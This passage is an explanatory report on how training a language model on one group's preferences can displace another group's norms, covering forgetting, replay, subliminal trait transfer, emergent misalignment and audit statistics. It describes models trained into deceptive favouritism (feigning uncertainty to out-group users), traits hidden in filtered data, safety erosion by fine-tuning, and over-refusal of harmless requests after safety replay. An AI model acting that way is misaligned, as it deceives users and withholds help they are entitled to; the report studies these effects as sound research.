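Two 2026 papers disagree about how much it matters whether a model learns from its own outputs. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* found that in distillation, the learning rate affected forgetting most. At equal learning rates, models that learned from their own outputs usually forgot slightly more. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* supports the advantage of reinforcement learning, reporting that it preserved more of a model's internal circuits. But the paper also found that reinforcement learning taught the new task more slowly, and that KL divergence did not fully predict forgetting.

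The link between distance and forgetting also appears in safety training. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 32 billion weights to be safe, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. Safety and helpfulness both fell as the models moved further from their starting point, though larger models lost less.

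Their remedy changes the first stage so that what the model learns can survive an ordinary second stage. It maximizes −λ · log(average of exp(−r / λ)) instead of the average reward. The smaller λ is, the more heavily this penalizes occasional low rewards. The formula comes from maximizing the worst average reward among all policies within a certain KL distance. After later training on code, a mathematics model trained this way had 22% higher accuracy than one trained with GRPO. Applied to B's norm, the method would penalize even rare blunt refusals, which later training could otherwise make common.

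### Replaying the earlier data

Developers can also put some of the earlier data back into the second stage, which is called replay. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, add a term that keeps the model's predictions on that data close to what they were:

total loss = loss on new data + λ · KL(π_old ‖ π) on earlier data

Marek and colleagues had the model generate text before the second stage, then replayed that text instead of stored data. This worked as well as replaying real pretraining data. When they taught a Llama model with 1 billion weights to write a hardware description language, replaying self-generated text almost eliminated the drop in its scores on general-knowledge tests. Training the model to imitate another model's pretraining data, however, increased forgetting.

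Replay does not add capacity to a model. A small model that had been trained on 20 tokens of text per weight improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. Another that had been trained on 17,000 tokens per weight had little capacity left, so improving its Spanish made its English worse, even with replay.

Replay also protects only what the replayed data cover. *Replay on Demand* (2026) automates the choice of examples and the amount of replay, but it still needs a representative pool of examples. In *RECALL* (2026), a study of robot control, success on earlier tasks was 90.0% with broad replay and 83.6% when the researchers replayed only data relevant to the new tasks. If a replay set contains none of B's judgments, B may get little protection. When the model generates its own replay data, a norm that rarely appears in its ordinary answers will also rarely appear in that data.

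Even broad replay can have mixed effects. *CapTrack* (2026) found that adding general data to legal training reduced forgetting of some abilities but worsened other forgetting, particularly in how the models behaved. Replay also helps little when there is little forgetting to prevent. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained robot models on a series of tasks with reinforcement learning and low-rank adapters. On one benchmark, the final success rate was 81.2% without replay and 80.2% with it.

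The effect also depends on what the model learns from each replayed example. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) fine-tuned two models on three unrelated tasks in turn, mixing 500 safety examples into each task's 5,000. The table shows how Mistral-7B changed relative to the original model.

| Use of the safety examples | Harmful requests it complied with | Harmless requests it refused |
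|---|---|---|
| Imitate the safe responses | −51.1 points | +53.4 points |
| Match the original model's output scores | −5.4 points | +5.1 points |

Replaying B's judgments during later training could make a model more deferential than people in B want. Training the model to match the earlier model's outputs would keep B's norm roughly where it was, but it would also preserve the earlier model's faults.

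When groups contradict each other, replaying the first group's data turns sequential training back into pooled training. If a developer mixes 500 of B's judgments into 5,000 of A's, B supplies about 9% of the data, and a reward model trained on the mixture would usually favour A wherever they disagree.

### Erased or only unexpressed

A displaced norm may still exist in the weights even if the model no longer follows it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, found that when performance falls, the model often still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task. They call this spurious forgetting.

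Safety training can partly survive later fine-tuning, even when a model stops refusing harmful requests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models that had complied with almost no harmful requests. After training on just 100 harmless examples, they complied with up to 85.7%. A few safety examples restored their refusals. Starting the response with a fixed refusal-like phrase also cut compliance by 50%, without retraining. A fixed phrase can't teach a model which requests are harmful, so much of what it had learned about refusing must have survived. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) also restored a fine-tuned model's safety behaviour. After three restoration steps, the model's losses on harmful examples had a correlation of 0.996 with those of the original model.

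Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, show how training can hide knowledge without erasing it. They trained a model on invented biographies, then on biographies of new people whose home towns and employers were drawn from a different set. The model's recall of some facts from the first biographies collapsed, partly recovered while it trained only on the new ones, and then slowly declined.

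At first, training on the new facts shifted the model's internal representations in one common direction, towards the new answers. This hid the old facts but preserved the differences between them. The common shift shrank once the model had learned the new facts individually, but smaller changes specific to each old fact kept accumulating and caused the lasting loss.

In a pretrained model with 1 billion weights, old facts came back during training only when the new facts were arbitrary, such as invented people with random employers, and not when they were the manufacturers of real products. A product's type helps predict its manufacturer, so the common shift remained useful. Even then, removing one direction from each weight matrix's update restored most of the old facts.

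Group norms may be more like the products. A's judgments reward bluntness in every refusal, so a shared shift towards bluntness would remain useful throughout the second stage, and further training on A would not restore B's norm. But Palit and colleagues studied facts, and preferences may behave differently.

### Does the model drift back towards pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretraining behaviour, which they call elasticity. They compare a model's datasets to springs joined end to end, with larger datasets as stiffer springs that stretch less under the same force. In their theory, when further training disturbs the model, its fit to each dataset worsens in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. Preference datasets are tiny compared with pretraining text, so their influence should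 disappear first.

Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe replies. Models trained on more positive reviews or safe replies started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The decline then slowed, which the researchers interpret as the model nearing its pretraining behaviour. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining. But the second round of training also taught the models to write negative or unsafe text, so these experiments can't fully separate a return to pretraining behaviour from ordinary learning on the new data.

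Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain the rebound without assuming a special pull towards pretraining. In the simplest version of their theory, when aligned and non-aligned responses are equally varied, the rebound force is proportional to 1 − 2S, where S is the probability that the model gives an aligned response. The force is negative when S is 0.9 and positive, with the same strength, when S is 0.1, so a badly misaligned model should rebound too. Less varied responses make the force stronger, which suggests that a norm learned from a few near-identical examples would be easier to reverse.

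If models tend to return to their pretrained behavior, and most pretraining text reflects group A's norm, later training on any subject could weaken group B's norm, even if the new data contain none of A's judgments. If most of that text reflects B's norm, the same training could help restore it. In Huang and colleagues' account, the effect on B's norm depends more on how one-sided the model has become and on what the new data contain.

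Huang and colleagues also found that after other training had weakened a behaviour, models relearned it faster than they had first learned it. Developers could use this to test whether a displaced norm has survived, by taking one model that used to follow B's norm and one that never did, and training both on the same small sample of B's judgments. If the first model learned the norm faster from a similar starting level, some of its earlier training had probably survived.

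## Whether a group's preferences spread to subjects the data never mentioned

Suppose a developer collects ratings only on everyday conversations about recipes, holidays and family messages, from raters who all live in one country. Training on those ratings might also move the model's answers on religion or immigration towards that country's opinions. Training would then displace other groups' norms on subjects the data never mentioned, and an auditor who searched the data would not find the cause.

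### Neutral conversations from four countries

*Do LLMs learn hidden preferences from neutral feedback*, an exploratory study by Priyank Shethia and a colleague at Stanford, looked for this effect, which they call subliminal preference transfer. They hypothesized that models trained on different countries' ratings would differ in style on neutral prompts, that each model's opinions would be closest to those of the country whose ratings it learned from, and that a classifier could identify that country from the model's style alone.

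Researchers took about 600 preference pairs from raters in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico, using only PRISM conversations that were not about values or controversial subjects. They then used DPO with low-rank adapters to train four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights.

The differences in style were slight. Of the 22 features compared in the American and British models' responses to 30 neutral prompts, three differed reliably. The American model used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British one used more question marks. Testing 22 features at the usual 5% level would produce about one such difference by chance. The classifier identified the model correctly 52.7% of the time, but always guessing "American" would have scored 51.7%, because 150 of the 290 responses were American.

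For opinions, the researchers compared the models' answers to GlobalOpinionQA with people's answers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. All four models scored about 0.74 for the United States and Britain and 0.70 to 0.72 for Chile and Mexico. The researchers then subtracted each model's average score for the other three countries from its score for its own country. The differences were +0.022 for the American model, +0.021 for the British, −0.016 for the Mexican and −0.033 for the Chilean, and none was statistically different from zero.

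That subtraction can't isolate the effect of training, because some countries are easier to match than others. Four identical models that scored 0.74 for the United States and Britain, 0.71 for Mexico and 0.70 for Chile would have produced nearly the same figures (+0.023, +0.023, −0.017 and −0.030). Comparing different models on the same country's opinions is a better test, and it didn't support the hypothesis either. The British model matched Chilean opinion slightly better than the Chilean model did.

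The researchers suggest that 600 pairs may be too few, and that the base model's existing opinions may have masked a weak effect. Many of the pairs probably reflected only slight preferences, since a gap of 2 points on PRISM's 100-point scale was enough to include one. The null result is consistent with Ali and colleagues' finding that group differences did not spread measurably from toxicity to emotional awareness, but it is weak evidence about larger models and datasets.

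### From fruit and football to politics

Other researchers tried to make training on tastes affect a model's politics. They gave Qwen3-14B a favourite fruit in its instructions and trained it to agree with users who liked the same fruit and contradict users who didn't. The model learned to do this for fruit. When the researchers switched to film genres and philosophical questions, it agreed with the two kinds of user about as often as the untrained model did. They had changed both the taste and the type of question, so it is unclear which change stopped the favouritism from spreading.

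In a second version, the researchers trained the model to help users who shared its taste in fruit and to evade questions from those who didn't. Some of this behaviour carried over to politics. When told that it supported the Democrats and that the user was a Republican, the model claimed to be unsure of the smallest prime number ending in 5. But the evasion disappeared when the prompt only hinted at the user's politics, so even deliberate training produced favouritism that depended on an explicit label. The researchers based this finding on reading examples, without a full count.

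*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) tested more directly whether opinions spread. Terry trained one copy of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on 99 examples of naming a favourite team from the American South, and another on 98 examples with teams from coastal states. If the team preferences spread to politics, the Southern model should have become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal.

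Both trained models' political answers changed a lot, but mostly in the same way. The original model almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9 on a scale from 0 to 9, while both trained models sometimes answered 1. The trained models also often rated their support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 0, while the original answered 5. One explanation of a score on abortion read "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Terry suggests that the training may simply have taught the models to express opinions, or made them less coherent.

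Without the coastal model for comparison, the Southern model's low scores on gay marriage could easily have passed for Southern politics.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

The evidence of spread is stronger when one model learns from another. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that didn't fit a strict number format, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. This student named owls as its favourite animal much more often, although its training data contained only numbers. The method also transmitted other animal preferences and broadly harmful behaviour.

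The effect generally failed when teacher and student came from different base models, and a theorem in the paper helps explain why. In a simplified version, teacher and student start from the same weights, and training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount τ. On any input, their outputs then differ by about Jτ, where the matrix J records how fast each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by:

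Δ = η · JᵀJτ, so that τ · Δ = η · ‖Jτ‖²

The second quantity can't be negative, so the student moves in the teacher's direction or not at all, whatever the input is about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so this guarantee no longer holds.

Human raters share no weights with the model they judge, so this theorem gives no reason to expect the model to pick up their politics. The theorem may matter more when a language model does the judging, since *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) found that a biased judge can pass its bias to a student model through preference labels.

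However, some traits do pass between unrelated models. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, draganover, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) had a Gemma model answer open-ended questions with a hidden preference for a subject such as Catholicism, the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. They filtered out every direct or indirect mention of the subject, yet Qwen and OLMo models trained on the remaining text came to favour it too. Ordinary prose, unlike strings of numbers, may carry associations that different models share.

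*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* comes closest to the case of human raters. Its method searches an existing preference dataset for the pairs whose labels agree most strongly with a chosen instruction. Models trained on the selected pairs acquired particular preferences, took on a different persona, or answered in a language that didn't appear in the data. The same subset had the same kind of effect on models with different architectures.

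Raters from one country could in principle act as a similar filter, if their choices on neutral subjects all leaned slightly towards what a person with their politics would say. But the method selects the most effective pairs, while raters choose for many reasons unrelated to politics. Nobody has shown that the ordinary judgments of one country's raters are consistent enough to have this effect.

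A failed transfer doesn't prove that the data lacked a signal, either. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the instruction that would best explain a set of number sequences. In 18 of 20 runs, they found one that named the teacher's favourite animal. Their method also worked on datasets that had failed to change a student. Some of those students acquired the preference when the researchers trained only the vectors that represent input tokens, instead of the usual low-rank adapters. The Stanford study used adapters too, so its models could have missed a signal in the ratings.

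These traits are still much simpler than the group leanings that Liu and colleagues looked for in distilled models. Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for research on more complex traits.

### Selecting a character the model already represents

Under one proposed mechanism, fine-tuning on a narrow set of judgments could change a model's opinions on many subjects at once. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of author. If the fine-tuning examples resemble the work of one kind, the model may start to write like that kind of author on every subject.

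*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes emergent misalignment, the best-known evidence on this question. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of this effect disappeared, so the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

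On this account, the training data serve the model as evidence about their author. A rival account is that the spread is a by-product of optimization, because some weight changes that help with the narrow task also affect other behaviour. The gradient rule can produce this without any notion of a character.

Nadaf tested whether the character exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same responses through the original 14-billion-parameter model with instructions describing either a reckless or a cautious speaker. The difference in activations between the two conditions pointed in similar directions across four unrelated domains. Removing those directions during harmful fine-tuning cut broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the measured directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

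This supports the idea of a pre-existing character, but removing the directions stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour as well as from extending it to other subjects. Intent also has a less dependable effect than the original experiment suggests. When Nadaf fine-tuned this model on the code data, the educational version produced misaligned answers at least as often as the insecure one.

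In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) controlled which wider value a model drew from the same examples. They first trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents attributed the preferences to a belief in affordability, and the second's to pro-American values. They then trained both copies on identical examples of the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture. The documents had less effect without the cheese examples.

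The explanation a model has already learned can therefore determine where a preference spreads. For group B, training on deferential refusals might make the model write like the sort of person it associates with deference, perhaps someone older and more religious. The opinions that spread would then reflect the model's idea of group B, which could be as inaccurate as its idea of Russian opinion on sex outside marriage. An audit that checked only for B's real opinions would miss the change. No experiment has yet tested this with ratings from real groups.

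### Do different personas share their preferences?

If personas share the parts of a model that represent preferences, changing one persona might also change others. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had two models choose between pairs of tasks and estimated how strongly each model favoured each task. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts these values from the model's activations, using only data from the default assistant persona.

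The probe also partly worked for an evil persona. That persona's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's, but the probe's predictions correlated at +0.24 with the persona's preferences. In Gemma-3-27B, pushing the activations along the probe's direction for one task and against it for the other raised the average chance of choosing the first task from about 5% to 95% across six personas.

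The personas thus seem to share part of an internal scale for ranking options, but they rank different options highest. A shared scale is compatible with opposite preferences, so it doesn't imply that teaching one persona a norm would teach it to the rest. Gilg and colleagues also found that probes work best on the persona they were trained on, so the sharing is only partial.

In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether patterns found in one model hold in another. They changed one of 57 persona attributes at a time, such as tolerance for risk, and measured how much the model's answers shifted. They did this for seven pairs of models, each pair being the same model before and after further training.

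Training strengthened some persona effects more than others. In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three types of task. These patterns helped predict OLMo-3's answers to new questions. In 40 of 42 transfers between models, a pattern taken from another model, with only its overall strength adjusted, did worse than assuming that training had multiplied every effect by the same number. Rewording the prompts also made the patterns less useful.

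DPO came closer to strengthening or weakening all persona effects together, though smaller changes may just be easier to describe this way. The results concern personas set by a prompt, but they are a reason not to assume that preferences that spread in one model will also spread in another.

### What decides between spread and containment

Even when preferences spread to new subjects, later training can erase the effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, taught a model values through documents, but the advantage disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction tuning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about misbehaving AI systems affected a model mainly in tests that resembled the documents, and that the effects tended to vanish after training on reasoning. By contrast, Google DeepMind's interpretability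 team found that traits held up in unfamiliar situations when the team followed the documents with chat examples demonstrating those traits. The examples may explain the difference, but the models and traits also differed.

| Condition | Expected result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher and student start from the same weights | Traits can spread through unrelated data | Tested for simple traits; does not apply to human raters |
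| The model has learned a value that explains the examples | The taste spreads to that value | Tested with cheese preferences |
| The examples suggest a particular kind of author | The author's other traits spread | Tested for harmful behaviour, with results that vary by model; conjecture for social groups |
| Unrelated training follows | The spread fades | Tested for values taught through documents, with mixed results |
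| A group's neutral choices consistently match its politics | Its opinions spread | Conjecture; the Stanford study found no such spread |

If a group's preferences did spread to new subjects, the spread would be hard to trace in a finished model. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that language models' answers to a questionnaire on moral values were closer to Americans' than to Chinese people's. Building the model in China, giving it a Chinese identity or asking in Chinese reduced the gap only slightly. The paper argues that training models to be harmless may favour the moral answers that Americans give. It also considers two other possible causes, the text the models learned from and Chinese developers' use of American models' output as training data. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train copies of one base model with and without the harmlessness data,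 then compare their moral answers.

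## How to detect that one group's norms have displaced another's

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 pairs of responses that people in groups A and B have judged. The groups prefer the same response in 800 pairs and different ones in the other 200. Before training, the model picks the shared preference in 70% of the 800 pairs and B's preferred response in 60% of the 200. After the developer trains it on A's judgments, it picks the shared preference in 90% of the 800 pairs but B's preferred response in only 20% of the 200.

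B's overall score before training = 0.8 · 70% + 0.2 · 60% = 68%

B's overall score after training = 0.8 · 90% + 0.2 · 20% = 76%

B's score rises because the model matches B's preference on 160 more agreed pairs and only 80 fewer disputed ones. Even if it matched B on none of the disputed pairs, B's score would still have risen to 72%, so no amount of displacement could have lowered the average in this case.

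The table adds a model that the developer could have trained on B's judgments instead.

| Model | Agreed pairs correct | Disputed pairs on which it sides with B | Overall score for A | Overall score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 60% | 64% | 68% |
| Trained on A | 90% | 20% | 88% | 76% |
| Trained on B | 90% | 80% | 76% | 88% |

Training on either group's preferences brings the same gain on pairs where the groups agree, so this gain transfers between them. The model trained on A scores 12 points lower on B's preferences than the model trained on B does, and the whole difference comes from pairs where the groups disagree.

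### Building the test

An auditor has to decide which pairs are disputed before scoring any model, and with few ratings per pair, chance produces many false disputes. Suppose 60% of the people in both groups prefer the same response. If five people from each group judge the pair, the two majorities will differ 43% of the time. With 25 people from each group, they will differ 26% of the time. The auditor can guard against this by sorting the pairs using half of each group's raters and scoring the models against the other half. Pairs on which the groups differed only by chance will then show no consistent difference in the second half.

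*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) shows why disputed items need a separate score. Its researchers collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts and compared the averages with scores from six reward models and four AI judges. The correlation was substantially lower for the responses that people disagreed about most. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since an average represents people's views less well when they disagree. Even so, a reward model's good overall record is a poor guide to how it handles disputed responses.

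The auditor then scores at least four models against both groups' judgments: the starting model, one trained on data from group A, one trained on the same amount of data from group B, and one trained on data from different members of A. The gap between the two A models shows how much the result depends on which members took part. Without the starting model's score, the auditor can't distinguish a norm that training displaced from one the model never had.

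When a model is trained with DPO in several stages, the auditor also needs a fixed reference model, because each stage usually takes the latest model as its reference, which resets every reward margin to zero. Suppose training on B raises a margin to 2 and training on A then lowers it by 0.5. The margin is −0.5 relative to the model at the start of the second stage, which looks like a reversal. But it is 1.5 relative to the original model, the reference Bhandari and colleagues used for individual pairs, so most of what the model learned from B is still there. Both margins measure only a change in preference, so the auditor should also sample responses to see what the model writes.

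Having raters judge the same responses twice shows how much of the remaining error comes from their own inconsistency. If raters pick the response they like less 10% of the time, independently on each occasion, they will agree with their own earlier choice 82% of the time. Even a perfect model would then match only 90% of their choices. This noise also shrinks measured changes, so a true fall of 40 points would appear as a fall of 32 points.

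The models' answers also vary from run to run. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing evaluations, the same model tested twice can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore includes a null test, which compares two samples from one model and should find no difference, as well as equivalence tests. To test for displacement this way, an auditor might decide in advance that a change of less than 5 points on the disputed pairs is too small to matter, and report that B's norm survived only if the data rule out a larger loss. A result that is "not significant" may only mean that the test was too small to detect a loss.

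As a positive control, the auditor trains a copy of the model to follow group A on the disputed subjects and checks that the test detects the change. If A and B speak different languages, native speakers of B's language should write B's prompts and judge the responses, because a translated test can carry over A's labels.

### How many disputed pairs are enough

The number of test items depends on the smallest loss worth detecting. If the auditor tests the two models on separate sets of items, each set needs about:

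n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

Here p1 and p2 are the shares of disputed pairs on which the model's choice matches B's before and after training. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real loss. For a drop from 55% to 45%, the formula gives 7.84 · 0.495 / 0.01, or about 390 items per set.

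Scoring both models on the same items takes far fewer, because items that are easy or hard for both no longer add noise. If c is the share of items on which the model's choice changes and d is the net drop, then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (c − d²) / d²

Suppose training moves 15% of the items from B's choice to A's and 5% the other way. The net drop is again 10 points, but c is 0.20, and about 150 items are enough. If a fifth of all pairs are disputed, finding those 150 means collecting ratings for roughly 750 pairs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a version of the calculation for language models that also accounts for how many answers the auditor samples from each model. In one example in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging 36 answers per question makes it possible to detect effects about a quarter as large as those detectable without averaging.

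Many existing tests are much smaller than this. The Mexican test in the PRISM experiment by Oh and colleagues had about 120 pairs. Even if every pair had been disputed, comparing two separate sets of that size would reliably detect only drops of about 18 points or more.

Rewording a question adds less information than asking a new one. If an auditor writes five versions of each question and the results for versions of the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the number of items has to triple, from 390 to 1,170. Ignoring this correlation makes results look too certain. *evalci* cites work in which standard errors that allowed for repeated sampling of the same item were over three times the usual ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* accounts for this correlation by resampling whole questions instead of individual rewordings.

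### Comparing whole distributions of answers

Accuracy on pairs treats each item as a choice with one right answer. For surveys and free text, an auditor may instead want to know whether the model gives each answer as often as people in a group do. The Jensen-Shannon distance compares two such distributions, P and Q, through their average M:

distance = √(½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(Q ‖ M)), where M = (P + Q) / 2

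With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Suppose 70% of people in B and 20% of people in A would send the uncle the deferential message. The model writes that message 60% of the time before training on A and 5% of the time afterwards.

| Model | Deferential messages | Distance to A | Distance to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 0.35 | 0.09 |
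| After training on A | 5% | 0.20 | 0.61 |

The model has moved away from B and towards A, as we would expect if A's norms had displaced B's. If it had moved away from both groups, a general loss of quality would be a better explanation. The model is also now more one-sided than A, the group it learned from.

The Jensen-Shannon distance ignores the order of the answers. If everyone in group B answers "never" on a scale of "always", "sometimes", "rarely" and "never", a model that always answers "rarely" is as far from B as one that always answers "always". The Wasserstein distance counts how many steps along the scale the answers would have to move, so the first model is one step away and the second is three. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) uses the Wasserstein distance for ordered answers and the Jensen-Shannon distance for the rest.

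Comparing averages can completely miss a difference between groups. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives an example in which four men and four women rated how offensive a comment was on a five-point scale. The men all chose the second or third point. Two of the women found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle and one found it very offensive. Both groups have the same average, so a model could match it without reproducing either group's judgments.

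Neither distance will be zero in practice, even for a model that matches the group perfectly, because survey samples are finite. Comparing two random halves of B's respondents shows how large a distance chance produces.

### Audits of reward models

*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest audit of this kind by number of personal traits. The researchers tested nine reward models with 2 to 27 billion weights on PRISM. They used each participant's scores to form pairs of responses and measured how often a reward model ranked a pair as the participant had. They then grouped participants by each of nine traits and recorded the gap between the best- and worst-served group for each trait.

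| Trait | Smallest gap among the nine reward models | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 points | 16.1 points |
| Location | 2.7 points | 8.1 points |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 points | 8.4 points |
| Gender | 0.8 points | 5.6 points |

The gap between the highest and lowest group tends to be larger when there are many groups and some are small, which may be partly why the religion figures look worst. If a reward model truly agreed with each of ten groups 60% of the time, and each group had 200 pairs, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 11 points. One of the nine reward models had a 10.1-point gap between religions that was not statistically significant, while another had an 8.1-point gap between locations that was highly significant. The tests may also overstate significance, since many pairs come from the same participant.

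The differences between locations are better supported, but their cause is uncertain. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so people in different places judged different conversations. A group that asked more controversial questions, or scored responses less consistently, would agree less with any reward model, even one trained on its own judgments. Having all raters judge the same responses, and scoring the reward model separately on pairs they agree on and pairs they dispute, would help to distinguish these explanations.

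In a second test, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, and compared the rewards. Answers written for the United States averaged −5.30 and those for Latin America −6.10. If two answers to one prompt differed by that much, the Bradley-Terry formula would give the American one a 69% chance of being preferred. Non-religious answers also received higher rewards than answers written for any religion. However, GPT-4o's portrayals of Muslims or Latin Americans may be stereotypes, so the reward model wouldn't necessarily give low rewards to what those people would say themselves.

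The same paper shows that the gap between groups can shrink while a model gets worse at comparing responses. The researchers fine-tuned a reward model with 3 billion weights to give equal scores to answers written for different groups. The average gap across the nine traits fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points, but the model's score on ordinary chat comparisons fell from 91.6 to 81.8. A reward model that gave every response the same score would have no gap, but it couldn't distinguish good responses from bad ones. An auditor should therefore report each group's accuracy alongside the gap.

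Elle audited seven older reward models using multiple-choice opinion questions instead of conversations. Elle scored every answer with each reward model, converted the scores into probabilities and compared these with people's answers. On PRISM, the models' similarity to the respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, where 1 is a perfect match. On OpinionQA, the models differed much less in which groups they matched best. Rankings of the groups by similarity to each model had an average correlation of 0.67, and the models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education.

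Part of the variation between reward models may come from the size of their scores. If one model's scores for two answers differ by 0.4, that becomes a split of 60% to 40%, while a difference of 2 in another model becomes 88% to 12%. Both models score the same answer higher, but only the first matches a population divided 60 to 40. The shared ranking of groups avoids this problem, but it may arise because a model with evenly spread probabilities matches a divided group better than a united one, whatever the groups believe.

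Both audits tested finished reward models without comparing them to the models before training. They show that the reward models match some groups' judgments and opinions less closely than others', which is a good reason to look for displacement but not evidence that it happened. A reward model's bias may also not carry over to the language model, as Ryan and colleagues found with a reward model's ranking of countries.

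### Looking inside the model

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, compared models before and after training. They ran preferred and rejected responses through versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen and recorded the activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Preferred and rejected responses had different average activations even in pretrained models.

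On three standard preference datasets, further training increased the distance between the two averages by up to 40%. On PRISM, by contrast, the averages were distinct in the pretrained model but much closer or no longer distinct after supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that training models on mainstream preferences erases the structure of other preferences, and that such models are poor judges for people outside the mainstream.

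The distance between the average activations for two kinds of response is a weak measure of what a model has retained, because it ignores how widely the activations spread around each average. If the distance and the spread both halve, the two kinds of response are as easy to tell apart as before. Galatolo and Beloucif measured how well the responses could be told apart by training a linear probe on the activations. Across nine combinations of model and standard dataset, the probe's accuracy changed by at most 2.1 points after the model was trained, even though the distances grew.

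For PRISM, the evidence of a loss consists of plots of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's activations, without matching probe accuracies from before and after training. These plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, so training may have moved the difference into a direction they leave out. The model would then still encode the preference, but differently. The paper describes the structure both ways, as "erased" in the main text and as "obscured" by training in an appendix.

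A more decisive test would be to train a new probe on each version of the model, using only pairs on which the groups disagree. If the new probes worked as well after preference training as before, the information would have survived in another form. If they failed after training, the information might be gone, or it might remain in a form that a linear classifier can't read. The next step would be to test whether the model relearns B's norm unusually quickly.

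The probe may also be detecting something other than norms. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models predict PRISM choices largely by recognizing which language model wrote each response. If the pretrained models' activations reflect the same cue, its disappearance would be weak evidence about anyone's norms. PRISM also contains many groups, including large numbers of British and American participants, so it is an imperfect stand-in for preferences outside the mainstream.

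Even a perfect probe can't replace a test of behaviour. A model has to distinguish blunt refusals from deferential ones to choose either. If training on A's preferences switches the model from deferential refusals to blunt ones, a probe might still separate the two as easily as before. High probe accuracy would then show that B's norm may be recoverable, even though users in B were receiving blunt messages.

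The activations can still be useful when a group has supplied few judgments. Galatolo and Beloucif trained a probe on 500 judgments from PRISM participants in Africa aged 18 to 24, then used it to label about 27,000 pairs for preference training. In six of eight comparisons, the model trained on these labels gave responses more similar to the group's preferred ones than a model trained on all of the group's own judgments did. However, the comparisons measured text similarity, and nobody from the group judged the responses.

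### AI judges and group labels

An AI judge that shares A's norms can score a loss for B as a gain. In the worked case, a judge that sided with A on every disputed pair would score the model as improving from 64% to 88%. On the disputed pairs alone, it would show a 40-point gain where people in B experienced a 40-point loss.

Language models used as judges do lean towards some groups. Occhipinti and colleagues had 23 open-weight models rate the politeness, intimacy or offensiveness of texts and compared their ratings with those of human annotators. When the prompt named no group, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. Elle, in contrast, found that reward models best matched the opinions of less educated Americans, so an auditor can't assume that a model's leaning on one task carries over to another.

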